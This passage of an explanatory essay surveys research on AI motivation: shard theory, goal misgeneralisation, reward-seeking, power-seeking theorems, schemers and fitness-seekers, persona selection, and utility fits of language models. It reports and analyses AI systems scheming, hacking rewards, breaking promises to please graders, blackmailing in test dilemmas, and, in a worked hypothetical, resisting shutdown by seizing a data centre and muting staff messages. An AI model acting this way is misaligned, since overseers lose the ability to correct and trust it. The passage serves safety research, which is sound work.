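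The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a grid of activations laid out like the maze. In 11 of them, high activations marked the position of the cheese. The team replaced the activations in these 11 channels with values recorded in a different maze, and repeated this across 200 mazes. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network to the matching part of the maze.

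The team also recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. The network then mostly behaved as if there were no cheese. Adding a similar difference for the corner drew it towards the corner, and neither edit interfered with the other. Separate influences on the network's decisions would explain these results. But adding the cheese difference didn't make the network seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner difference didn't make it seek the corner less, so the edits couldn't simply turn each influence up or down. Moving the actual cheese also steered the network better than any edit, which suggests that the team had found only part of the mechanism behind its decisions.

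### How earlier training persists

The corner influence survived because training barely penalized it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) proves a general result of this kind. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and heading for the corner is a mistake in only 1% of training mazes. An agent that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best possible score, it can produce this agent, even if the agent would fail in almost every maze after deployment. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how often it does.

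One remedy for goal misgeneralisation is to keep choosing training mazes where the current agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. An agent that falls at most 0.01 short in every maze also stays within 0.01 of the best score on any mix of those mazes. In experiments, existing versions of this method reduced goal misgeneralisation but didn't always prevent it. They also need a reward that is correct in the unusual cases, and developers may not have one.

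Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, examined what remains of an old goal after training on a new one. They trained 298 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze, some with one goal and others with two in sequence. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects.

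Old goals still influenced agents after training on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross was still drawn to blue objects and to diamonds. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross learned much less about crosses than one trained only on the red cross. Its attraction to red already led it to the new goal, so it had little left to learn from the reward. Swapping the order of two goals could therefore change an agent's final preferences, mainly when the goals shared a colour or shape.

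Brown and Young built a model that predicts these preferences from an agent's training history. An object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape, and training on one object also raises the value of similar ones. Their fitted similarities imply that an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on a red cross will value a blue cross 63% as much as the red cross, and a red diamond 29% as much. With 57 parameters shared by all the agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 88% of cases that weren't near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was correct in 77%.

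These results support shard theory's account of how past rewards shape an agent, since the effects of those rewards persist and add up, but they don't show that preferences depend on context. Brown and Young gave each agent a single score for each object, and these scores predicted about 90% of the choices held out from fitting. Their model is a random utility model, so an agent shaped by several past rewards can look from outside like one with a single noisy utility function.

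However, the experiment was not designed to find reversals like those seen with the cheese, because it averaged its results for each pair of objects over 100 mazes. It also used only one network design and trained each agent only once.

### When a model already knows about reward

In 2022, Turner argued that an agent learns about reward too late for reward-focused thoughts to become its main motive. In a later essay on reward hacking, Turner withdrew this argument for language models, which train on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen.

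He still held that language models do not primarily want reward. Most of what people call reward hacking, such as writing the expected test answers straight into a program, is an unintended way of completing the task and doesn't involve tampering with the reward itself. He cited an experiment in which a Claude model from Anthropic altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He said he would be proven wrong if, after ordinary training, a system chose reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself.

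Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested a related idea on snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

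| Snapshot | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. This is much more sensitivity to reward than Turner's 2022 essay would suggest. The behavior doesn't meet his conditions, though, because breaking the promise also completed the task and the model didn't tamper with anything. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

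Reward-seeking can depend on context. A model may base its decisions on what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training. This fits shard theory well, since the grader's approval would be one of several influences on the model's decisions and would be strongest in situations where training rewarded seeking it.

### What counts as a shard

Udell and Noosphere89 define shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations in neural networks". This definition fits nearly any working part of a network. It doesn't specify how many neurons make up a shard, whether two shards can share neurons, or when two shards count as one. The weighted sum has a similar weakness, because someone who can choose the activations after seeing what an agent did can explain almost any behavior.

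Defenders can answer that experiments will make the concept more precise. In the maze network, the cheese influence would be the activations that researchers can edit to change cheese-seeking and little else. The 11 channels come close, but they are incomplete and also carry some other information. The objection still rules out explanations after the fact, because an appeal to shards explains a choice only if there is an independent measure of which influences were active.

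Other critics doubt that the theory fits people. Twin studies suggest that political attitudes are partly heritable, though defenders reply that genes may affect how the brain learns without specifying what it comes to value. People also learn a great deal from imitation and instruction, and can deliberately override a conditioned urge. *Shard Theory* acknowledges that it doesn't fully explain how adults become better at recognising their past mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any new reward. These objections weaken the hope that AI systems will acquire humane values because people supposedly acquired theirs from simple rewards, but they don't change how policy gradient training works.

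Shard theory makes some predictions, so the charge that it predicts nothing is too strong. The overview predicts that simple agents will pick up many stand-ins for reward, rather than just one or reward itself, and the maze network had at least two. Turner's conditions are also testable, but they test his claim about reward, and a robot with a fixed utility function that counts rubbish in bins would also meet them.

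Nobody has yet used the theory to forecast which influence will outweigh the others when a large model faces a new situation. Brown and Young do something similar for mazes, using a method inspired by research on animal conditioning. The overview itself said in 2022 that the theory was "probably not going to pan out", but that the rival accounts were no better supported.

### When an influence would seek power

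For an AI made of shards to seek power as a means to something else, it needs an influence that plans ahead and is active when the opportunity appears. A reflex that starts the next simulation when one finishes will never lead to a break-in at a data centre. Several features of training make the dangerous combination more or less likely:

- Long tasks reward planning, and varied tasks teach an influence to activate in many contexts. An AI trained on short, narrow tasks may have only reflexes.
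- An opportunity that resembles a training task will activate the influences that training strengthened. An unfamiliar one may activate them weakly, or activate restraining influences just as weakly.
- Restraint works only if it is active at the same moment. Training may do little to strengthen it for real chances to seize power, because these are rare in training.

Training can also directly strengthen an AI's tendency to seek resources. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they believe will lead to it. If developers reward an AI for acquiring computing power because it usually helps, the AI may come to pursue computing power without any plan for using it.

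Influences that can plan would have an advantage over those that can't. *Shard Theory* predicts that they would work around simpler influences that get in their way and guard against being weakened. In one of its examples, someone who dislikes their own selfish streak turns down a top law school because years there would strengthen it. Pope similarly suggested that an AI would probably want to control Turner's reward button to stop others from changing its values. He classed this as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

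Leading shard theorists accept a version of instrumental convergence, but they doubt that a trained AI will be a single planner with the same goal in every context. That doubt is reasonable for a maze-solving network, but it offers less reassurance about systems trained on long and varied projects, because such training rewards planning in almost every context.

### The simulation-running AI in two contexts

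The firm's AI again faces a shutdown at midnight and has found passwords for the neighbouring data centre. This time it has two influences, which push for its three options with these strengths:

| Influence | Accept the shutdown | Carry on | Take the extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the simulations | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Do as the staff ask | 10 | 0 | −10 |

In the first context, a staff member tells the AI in a chat window that it will be shut down at midnight. The message activates the second influence at 0.9 and leaves the first at 0.5. Accepting the shutdown scores 9, carrying on scores 2, and taking the computing power scores −4, so the AI accepts the shutdown.

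In the second context, the AI is working through its job queue and reads about the same order in a scheduling file. The first influence is fully active and the second is at 0.2. Accepting now scores 2, carrying on scores 4 and taking over the data centre scores 8, so the AI takes over. It knows the same things about the order and the risks in both contexts, so an AI with a fixed utility function would have chosen the same action each time.

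If the first influence were only a reflex, it would not count in favor of the takeover. In the job queue, the takeover would score −2 and the AI would carry on past midnight.

If the firm tests the AI ten times in the chat window, the AI will accept shutdown every time, and the firm will learn little about how it behaves in the job queue. To prevent the takeover, the firm would have to train the AI to follow orders it finds while working, until those orders raise the second influence's activation above 0.5.

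A planning influence might interfere with that solution. While working through its queue in the early evening, the AI could predict that a message from the staff would lead it to accept the shutdown, and mute the chat window before one arrives. In the chat window, where the other influence guides its decisions, it might instead tell the staff about the passwords so that they can change them.

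## Dispositions of the whole policy

A policy covers every situation an AI could meet, including many that nobody has tested. We can describe patterns in a policy without knowing whether shards, a stored utility function or something else produces them. A disposition is a stable pattern of this kind, described without assuming that the agent ranks outcomes. Shutting down when the staff ask is a disposition, whereas wanting the staff to stay in control is a goal, because it names an outcome the AI would work towards.

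Compare an AI that keeps its promises with one that maximises the number of promises it keeps:

| Situation | Keeps its promises | Maximises promises kept |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise today would bring in five new customers to make promises to | Keeps today's promise | Breaks it |
| It could promise a thousand strangers to wish them good morning | Has no reason to | Makes the promises and keeps them |
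| The staff want to switch it off, and it owes nobody anything | Has no reason to resist | Resists, because it could go on to keep more promises |

The first AI's disposition is a condition on its policy. Whenever the AI has promised to do something and can do it, it does so with a probability close to 1. The condition leaves open what the AI does the rest of the time. The second AI has a score for every option in every situation, so it has a reason to gain customers, computing power and time.

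The condition makes firm predictions in some new situations, such as a promise to a stranger about an unfamiliar job. It makes none when two promises conflict, when nobody has promised anything, or when it is unclear whether an offhand "sure" was a promise. It also does not guarantee that the AI will accept a shutdown, because if the AI has promised a customer a result by morning, stopping at midnight would break that promise.

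A bigger difficulty is that the same record can fit two dispositions. If the AI has so far made only promises that someone could check, "keeps its promises" and "keeps promises that someone can check" fit the record equally well. To choose between them, we need to know how training shapes a policy.

### Power-seeking without optimal choices

The power-seeking theorems of Turner and colleagues covered only optimal policies, which real training rarely produces. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped that requirement. Its result applies to any decision procedure with adjustable parameters, such as a utility function or the rewards used in training.

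A procedure is retargetable from a small set of outcomes A to a larger set B if some rearrangement of its parameters turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. If n different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

The example is a Pac-Man game simplified to three endings: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. The endings have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The agent is error-prone, picking the best ending 60% of the time, the second best 30% and the worst 10%.

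| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Chance that the agent survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 40% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 40% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 70% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 70% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 90% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 90% |

Only the first two settings make death likelier than survival. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry turns both into settings that favour survival, and swapping those of the ghost and the apple turns them into two more. So n is 2, and four of the six settings favour survival. An agent that always picked the worst ending would also survive in four of the six settings. The result depends on how many endings the parameters can steer the agent towards, however badly it chooses.

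An agent that walks into the ghost no matter what its utilities are is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A similarly fixed disposition could protect people. If an AI shuts down on request no matter what task its developers train it for, rearranging the task rewards won't make it resist.

But developers usually want training methods they can apply to many tasks. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game about collecting treasure. An older learning algorithm called DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so changing the rewards can't make it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can reach both a key in the first room and a sword outside that room. If the key is worth more, the agent stays in the room, but swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more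 retargetable and will therefore produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward.

"Most settings" still gives every rearrangement equal weight, as in the earlier theorems. Developers who can easily redirect a method can also direct it towards outcomes that don't require power, and the theorem doesn't give the odds that they will choose badly. Turner and Tadepalli exclude AI systems that share human interests, and they don't yet see how to apply the theorem to infinite worlds that an agent only partly observes.

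### Trained agents in new situations

Training rules out many goals, so a more relevant count would include only those that remain. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) attempted such a count in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume an agent learns its own reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function that makes the agent's behaviour optimal in all the states it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end.

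Now put the agent in a state it has never visited, where it can shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to a final state that pays its reward once. Staying on leads to other new states that the agent can visit repeatedly. The rewards of all these states had no effect on training, so we can swap them and remain within the compatible set. (This requires that the agent couldn't have reached these states during training by acting differently. Otherwise a high reward there could make its training behaviour suboptimal.)

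Suppose an agent can either shut down or stay forever in one of three states, where each visit counts half as much as the one before. Staying in a state is then worth twice its reward, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If the reward is 8 for shutdown and 3, 2 and 1 for the other states, staying is worth at most 6, so the agent shuts down. If the 8 is swapped with any of the other rewards, staying in that state is worth 16, so the agent stays. Each reward function that leads to shutdown therefore has three counterparts that lead the agent to stay, so it avoids shutdown for at least three quarters of the compatible goals. With n such states, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

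The proof assumes that:

- the agent learns a goal, and is equally likely to learn any compatible one;
- the world has finitely many states and actions;
- no reward is negative;
- the agent gives enough weight to later rewards;
- from the new situation, it cannot get back to any state it visited in training.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumption of equal likelihood. Under that assumption, an AI's attitude to a new shutdown request is independent of how it learned to respond to earlier ones, but neural networks usually generalize from similar cases to some extent. The conclusion also depends on the ban on negative rewards, because an AI that expected only losses from staying on would have a reason to shut down.

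Thorstad expects many of his objections to Turner and colleagues to apply to later theorems that build on their work. His Dreamland example, a network of harmless states, does raise a problem here. Adding nine states in which the AI counts sheep raises n from 3 to 12 and the guaranteed share from 75% to 92%, without making the AI more dangerous. Still, the proof identifies a real gap. Training constrains behaviour only in the situations it covered, and several goals can fit that training perfectly.

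### Motives that look alike in training

We could ask which goals training strengthens, instead of counting goals. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen, 2025) starts from cognitive patterns, which are much like shards. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces causes training to strengthen it. Some patterns are motivations, which push for actions the AI believes will lead to a particular result. Mallen uses motivations to predict the AI's behaviour, without claiming that its network contains separate parts for beliefs and desires.

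The model comes with a causal graph. For an AI that learns to write code, a simplified version looks like this:

actions → tests passed and a high score from a reward model → reward → influence in deployment → long-term power → more paperclips

To predict how well a motivation will do, we find its target on the graph and ask whether pursuing that target also leads to influence in deployment, when people put the AI to real work. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file where the developers record rewards. Training will strengthen this motivation if the AI can raise the number only by passing tests, but not if it can edit the file without changing the reward used in training.

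Three kinds of motivation do as well as possible on this graph:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, influence in deployment, or something that leads closely to them.
- Schemers want something that influence in deployment would bring about, such as more paperclips in the long run. They earn reward as a means of getting there.
- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, with weights that together produce high reward. Some of the motives may be plain rules about actions, with no goal behind them.

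An AI with the motives its developers intend may earn slightly less reward. If 2 of 100 tests contain mistakes, an AI that writes the code its developers want passes 98, while all three kinds above pass 100. Real training usually stops well short of the highest possible reward, so it could still produce the intended motives. Mallen notes that current models seem to stay fairly close to what they learned from predicting text. Developers can also change the instructions to ask for the behaviour that training rewards.

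After training, the three kinds can behave differently. In an "honest test", developers truthfully offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) distinguishes AIs that want reward from those that want influence because the two should respond differently to this test.

| What the AI wants | Response to an honest test | When it would seek power |
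|---|---|---|
| Reward on its current task | Takes the offer, if it believes it | When it could secure the reward by force before the task ends |
| Influence in deployment | Refuses, because the developers would replace it | When nobody could remove it afterwards |
| A long-term goal | Usually refuses, for the same reason | When power would serve the goal and the risk is low enough |
| A mixture of narrow motives | Depends on the mixture | Depends on the mixture, and perhaps never |

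How much power a reward-seeker would want depends on how long it thinks its task will last. An AI that expects its reward after building one piece of software has little time to take over anything, while one that treats its whole deployment as a single task has much more time. Reward-seeking copies of an AI also don't share a goal, so one would probably report another's misconduct if it were rewarded for doing so.

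Schemers differ from fitness-seekers because almost any long-term goal gives them a use for long-term power, and because copies with the same goal have a reason to cooperate. The usual argument for instrumental convergence applies to schemers with little change. It applies to fitness-seekers only when taking control is the surest way to get what they want, which people could often have given them with little sacrifice.

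Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) describes four ways in which fitness-seekers could nevertheless help to disempower people:

- They do work that only looks good, and people rely on it when making decisions about safety.
- One copy acquires an ambitious goal during deployment and passes it to others through shared memory or files.
- Someone else offers them the reward they want in exchange for help with a takeover.
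- They become capable enough that forcing the outcome they want is more reliable than trusting people to provide it.

The second route is a particular problem for describing an AI by its dispositions, because the dispositions measured at the start of deployment might not last. Training against misconduct could also make things worse. If developers keep removing AI systems that fail honest tests, they may end up with one that wants influence or has a long-term goal, since either kind of system has a reason to pass.

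### Counting schemers

One argument for expecting schemers is that many different motives could lead an AI to scheme. It could scheme for paperclips, staples or any other long-term goal, whereas there are only a few ways to want reward or deployment. If training is equally likely to produce any of these motives, it will probably produce a schemer.

This count has the same weakness as the count of end states. We can count one schemer as two by distinguishing large paperclips from small ones, but that doesn't make scheming more likely.

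A defender can rightly reply that this count, unlike the earlier ones, includes only motives that earn high reward. Since these motives all produce the same behaviour in training, rewarding behaviour can't favour one over another. But training may favour some for other reasons. A schemer has to work out that reward serves its distant goal, a step that a fitness-seeker can skip. If a schemer never meets a case in training where it should stop seeking reward, the part that checks for such cases may gradually disappear, leaving an AI that simply wants reward.

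Suppose there are 1,000 possible long-term goals and 10 ways to seek fitness. If all 1,010 are equally likely, the chance that a model is a schemer is 99%. If the extra reasoning makes each schemer a thousandth as likely as each fitness-seeker, the chance falls to 9%. Nobody knows how much less likely the extra reasoning makes each schemer, so counting goals is weak evidence about how likely scheming is. Mallen considers the count alongside simplicity, speed and what the model learned from predicting text.

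Mallen also concedes that the order of events in training may matter more than the graph accounts for. For example, an AI caught cheating early in training may never try a subtler cheat that would have worked. Reflection during deployment could also change an AI's motives, and selection during training gives little evidence of how.

### Character

People often describe one another's dispositions as character traits, such as honesty or ambition. In 2023 the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed describing chatbots as playing a role. We can then talk about what the character wants without attributing the same desires to the language model that plays it.

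*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) develops this idea and gathers evidence for it. A language model first learns to predict text, which requires it to model the people and fictional characters in it. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, and users deal mainly with that character.

On this account, training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like a character who would give it. This would explain an odd result in which a model trained to slip security flaws into code began to express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. When the training prompts asked for insecure code, the model didn't become hostile in general, presumably because writing insecure code on request doesn't suggest malice.

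A character can seek power for reasons that have little to do with what training rewarded. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with a line about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued it with "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that anything in its later training encouraged that goal, and think the model drew on stories about AI. So a model's talk of taking over isn't, by itself, good evidence that it has worked out that power would help it reach its goals. But a character can have goals and plan for them, as people do, so thinking of an AI as a character doesn't rule out instrumental convergence.

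Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an AI's behaviour the Assistant character explains. The possibilities range from a language model that runs the character like an operating system and has no goals of its own to an alien agent that plays the character for its own purposes. They also ask whether models will remain like characters as developers do more reinforcement learning. A commenter in the online discussion of *the persona selection model* thought this question especially important because reinforcement learning comes to outweigh learning from text in the scenario *AI 2027*. Mallen likewise expects imitation to matter less as developers optimise behaviour harder. The character account may therefore describe present systems better than later ones.

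### Virtues and the reasons behind them

Some proposals aim to give an AI virtues rather than goals. An honest agent tells the truth itself rather than trying to maximise honesty in the world, which might sometimes require a lie. This removes one common reason to gather power. Redwood Research suggests giving AI systems rule-based and virtue-based constraints against acquiring power-seeking values, to make their motives less likely to drift during deployment.

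A virtue is useful only if it extends to new cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested how training affects this in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They then trained versions of the model on different sets of examples and gave them the same test. The size of each set is in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

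| Added training | Tokens | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples that gave good reasons for the right choice helped a great deal, while thousands of examples of the choice alone barely helped. In the advice set, the AI never faced temptation itself but gave users thoughtful answers in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. The quality of those answers was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misconduct rate was 19%.

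A low score on the dilemmas could still reflect a narrow habit. On a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, whereas training on close copies of the dilemmas didn't improve the audit results. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefits of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning in the team's tests.

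This fits the idea that training can shape a character who then acts well in unfamiliar situations. But the character seems incomplete, because after training on the constitution, the model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what the model itself believes. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why their methods work, and they tested them mainly on small and mid-sized models. They also don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

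The successful methods show that a disposition can generalize well beyond its training examples, but they don't justify assuming that it will hold in a case as unusual as a real chance to take over. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Claude might still take harmful action on its own in situations their tests don't cover.

### The simulation-running AI

The firm's AI again faces a shutdown at midnight and has the passwords for the neighbouring data centre, with a 30% risk of discovery if it uses them. What it does depends on what lies behind its good record so far:

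| What guides the AI | Midnight shutdown | The data centre |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition to stop when told, and nothing else we know of | Accepts | No prediction |
| A disposition to keep promises, after promising a customer results by morning | Carries on, unless it also promised the staff to stop | No prediction |
| Reward for tonight's work | Accepts if the staff reward obedience | Breaks in if that raises its expected reward |
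| Influence in deployment | Accepts, so that the firm keeps using it | Leaves it alone, because 30% is too risky |
| A long-term goal | Accepts if it expects the firm to run it again | Waits for a safer opportunity |
| The character of a conscientious employee | Accepts | Leaves it alone and reports the passwords |

Suppose the firm thinks there is a 60% chance that its AI has the conscientious character, a 25% chance that it wants reward and a 15% chance that it has a long-term goal. If the AI knows that the staff are watching and will reward obedience, all three kinds accept the shutdown and leave the data centre alone, so ten nights of good behaviour under these conditions don't change the firm's probabilities.

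The firm then runs an honest test by offering the AI a high reward for ruining the night's results. An AI that wants reward and believes the offer accepts it, while a conscientious AI and one with a long-term goal both refuse. If the AI refuses, the chance that it is conscientious rises from 60% to 80%, but the chance that it has a long-term goal also rises, from 15% to 20%. A refusal would be weaker evidence if the firm had trained the AI on such offers beforehand, because an AI that wants reward could have learned not to believe them.

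## Which model fits the choices of current language models

If a language model picks a car over $3,000, its answer fits nearly every account of its motivation. To tell the accounts apart, we have to change the question and see how the answer changes.

| Account | Reword the question | Add $100 to the $3,000 | Ask many times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed utility function | Same answer | Ends any exact indifference | Same answer, ties aside |
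| Preferential gap | Still no preference | Still no preference | Depends on the rule for choosing across gaps |
| Random utility | Same odds | Slightly better odds for the money | Answers vary most when the options are close in value |
| Context-dependent influences | Answer may flip | May matter in one wording and not in another | Steady within one wording |

The table has no separate row for vector-valued objectives because the choices they produce look like those of other models. They look like the choices of a fixed utility function when the objectives are combined in a weighted sum, and like those of an agent with gaps in its preferences when options are compared only by Pareto dominance. A disposition predicts only the choices it covers, such as refusing to rank people by nationality.

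### Fitting utilities to 23 models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and told them to choose one by answering only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and again with the order reversed.

They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a random utility model in which each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is:

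P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns a distance on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the two variances add up to 1, equal means give a probability of 50%, a mean higher by 1 gives 84%, and a mean higher by 2 gives 98%.

Larger models looked more coherent on each of the main measures. They were more decisive, which the researchers treated as a sign of completeness. They had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The largest models had cycles in under 1% of sampled triples, whereas coin tosses would produce them in 25%. Their fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better, and their utility for a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes.

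The fitted utilities of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, relabelled the options or put pages of software code before the questions. So the answers aren't arbitrary, and any rival account has to explain this stability.

### Why a good fit is not one stable function

Some of the coherence comes from the scoring method. Mazeika and colleagues scored the fit only on which option the model chose more often. A model that picks the car 55% of the time and one that always picks it both count as preferring the car, so a model can score high even if its individual answers vary a lot.

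The choice of outcomes also helps explain why cycles are rare, since a random utility model predicts few cycles when most options are far apart in utility. Nearly any reader of English text, for example, would rank a kayak above an asteroid strike.

Averaging over the two orders also hides cases where the model picks whichever option comes first. GPT-4o did this when asked to choose between a car and $3,000, but it chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering "A", the first option, expresses indifference, and averaging does make the utilities fit better. But a preferential gap would produce the same answers. An indifferent model should switch to the money at $3,100, while one with a gap could go on answering "A". Changes of $2,000 and $7,000 are too large to distinguish the two explanations.

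A result in "Utility Engineering" is also hard to reconcile with a utility function that is fixed over time. When GPT-4o was offered $1,000 now or another sum later, its choices fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, and that curve fitted better in more capable models. Suppose a sum M that arrives in t months is worth M/(1 + 0.1t). Then the model prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which is worth only $923. If both payments are delayed by a year, they are worth $455 and $480, so the model prefers to wait for the $1,200. Once the year has passed, it would choose the $1,000 instead. The experiment always offered money now as one option, so it didn't test for this reversal, but the curve implies one if it applies at every date.

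A random utility model automatically fits a language model's answers to any single question. The network gives each possible next word a score and picks a word with probability proportional to e raised to that score. Scores of 2 for "A" and 1 for "B" give "A" a 73% chance, which is what one standard random utility model predicts for options with those utilities. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) therefore sets out further conditions that the scores must meet to count as stable preferences. The evidence has to come from whether answers to different questions are consistent with each other.

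*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) examined this with harder comparisons. Seven open-weight models judged pairs of jokes, chose which of two people a runaway car should kill, and said which city was larger or which isotope had the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

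Random noise around one ranking can produce a few cycles by chance, so Chawla and colleagues tested a stricter condition to see whether noise explained these cycles. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C at least 70% of the time. All seven models broke this rule by more than chance allows, even with the wording and order of the options held constant. But the rule assumes that all items are equally noisy, and Mazeika and colleagues let some outcomes be noisier than others. Breaking the rule therefore doesn't by itself rule out their model. A lasting cycle like the athlete's does rule it out, because in a Thurstonian model the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

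Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model's answers come from several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model uses one of these three at random, with equal odds:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

The model will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. It draws a whole utility function at once from a distribution, instead of adding separate noise to each option.

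On the car dilemmas, their method found the equivalent of 4.9 equally weighted rankings in DeepSeek-R1 14B, 2.6 in human answers and one in Gemma 4 31B. A mixture of rankings often explained the inconsistencies better than a single noisy ranking. But the rankings don't necessarily reflect competing values, since the method also found nearly five in OLMo 3 7B for the populations of American cities, a question with a right answer. Mixtures also don't explain every inconsistency, since Gemma 4 31B broke the stricter rule on all four tasks, though the method found only one ranking on three of them. Chawla and colleagues mention correlated noise and comparisons on several dimensions as other possible sources of cycles.

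Models' answers can also be inconsistent when they are asked for amounts instead of choices. If a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a kettle, it should also estimate that she would pay $20 to swap the kettle for the lamp. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, ran checks of this kind and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. The models were judging another person's preferences, so the result is more relevant to using models as advisers than to the models' own preferences.

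### When the answer format matters

The best-known result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues derived this ratio by fitting U(N) = a × ln(N) + b to the utilities of saving N lives in each country, then calculating which numbers of lives had equal utility. Because the curves are logarithmic, the ratio is very sensitive to the fitted values of a and b. A gap of 2.3 between two countries' values of b gives a ratio of about 10 to 1 if a is 1 for both, but about 100 to 1 if a is 0.5.

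In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time.

A fixed function that values the lives equally could explain both results, if a small bias breaks ties when the model has to choose. A preferential gap could also explain them, as could a trained disposition never to rank lives by nationality. To separate these explanations, a researcher could offer 11 lives in one country against 10 in another and keep the neutral option. An indifferent model would save the 11, while a model with a gap might still answer "No preference". Under any of these explanations, we can infer little from the ten-to-one ratio about what GPT-4o would do when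 it can decline to choose.

Khan and colleagues also put 180 survey questions to five models, changing only the order of the answer options or whether the model replied with a number or with words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. Attitude surveys cover matters of degree, where a small change in format is enough to change the answer, so this result may conflict less than it seems to with the stability that Mazeika and colleagues found.

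Larger changes of setting may affect a model's choices more than rewording does. *Utility Engineering* put irrelevant code in front of its questions, which left the model's role unchanged. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) varied the deployment context and found that models' preferences between countries shifted. Context-dependent influences would produce such a shift, but a utility function over outcomes alone would not.

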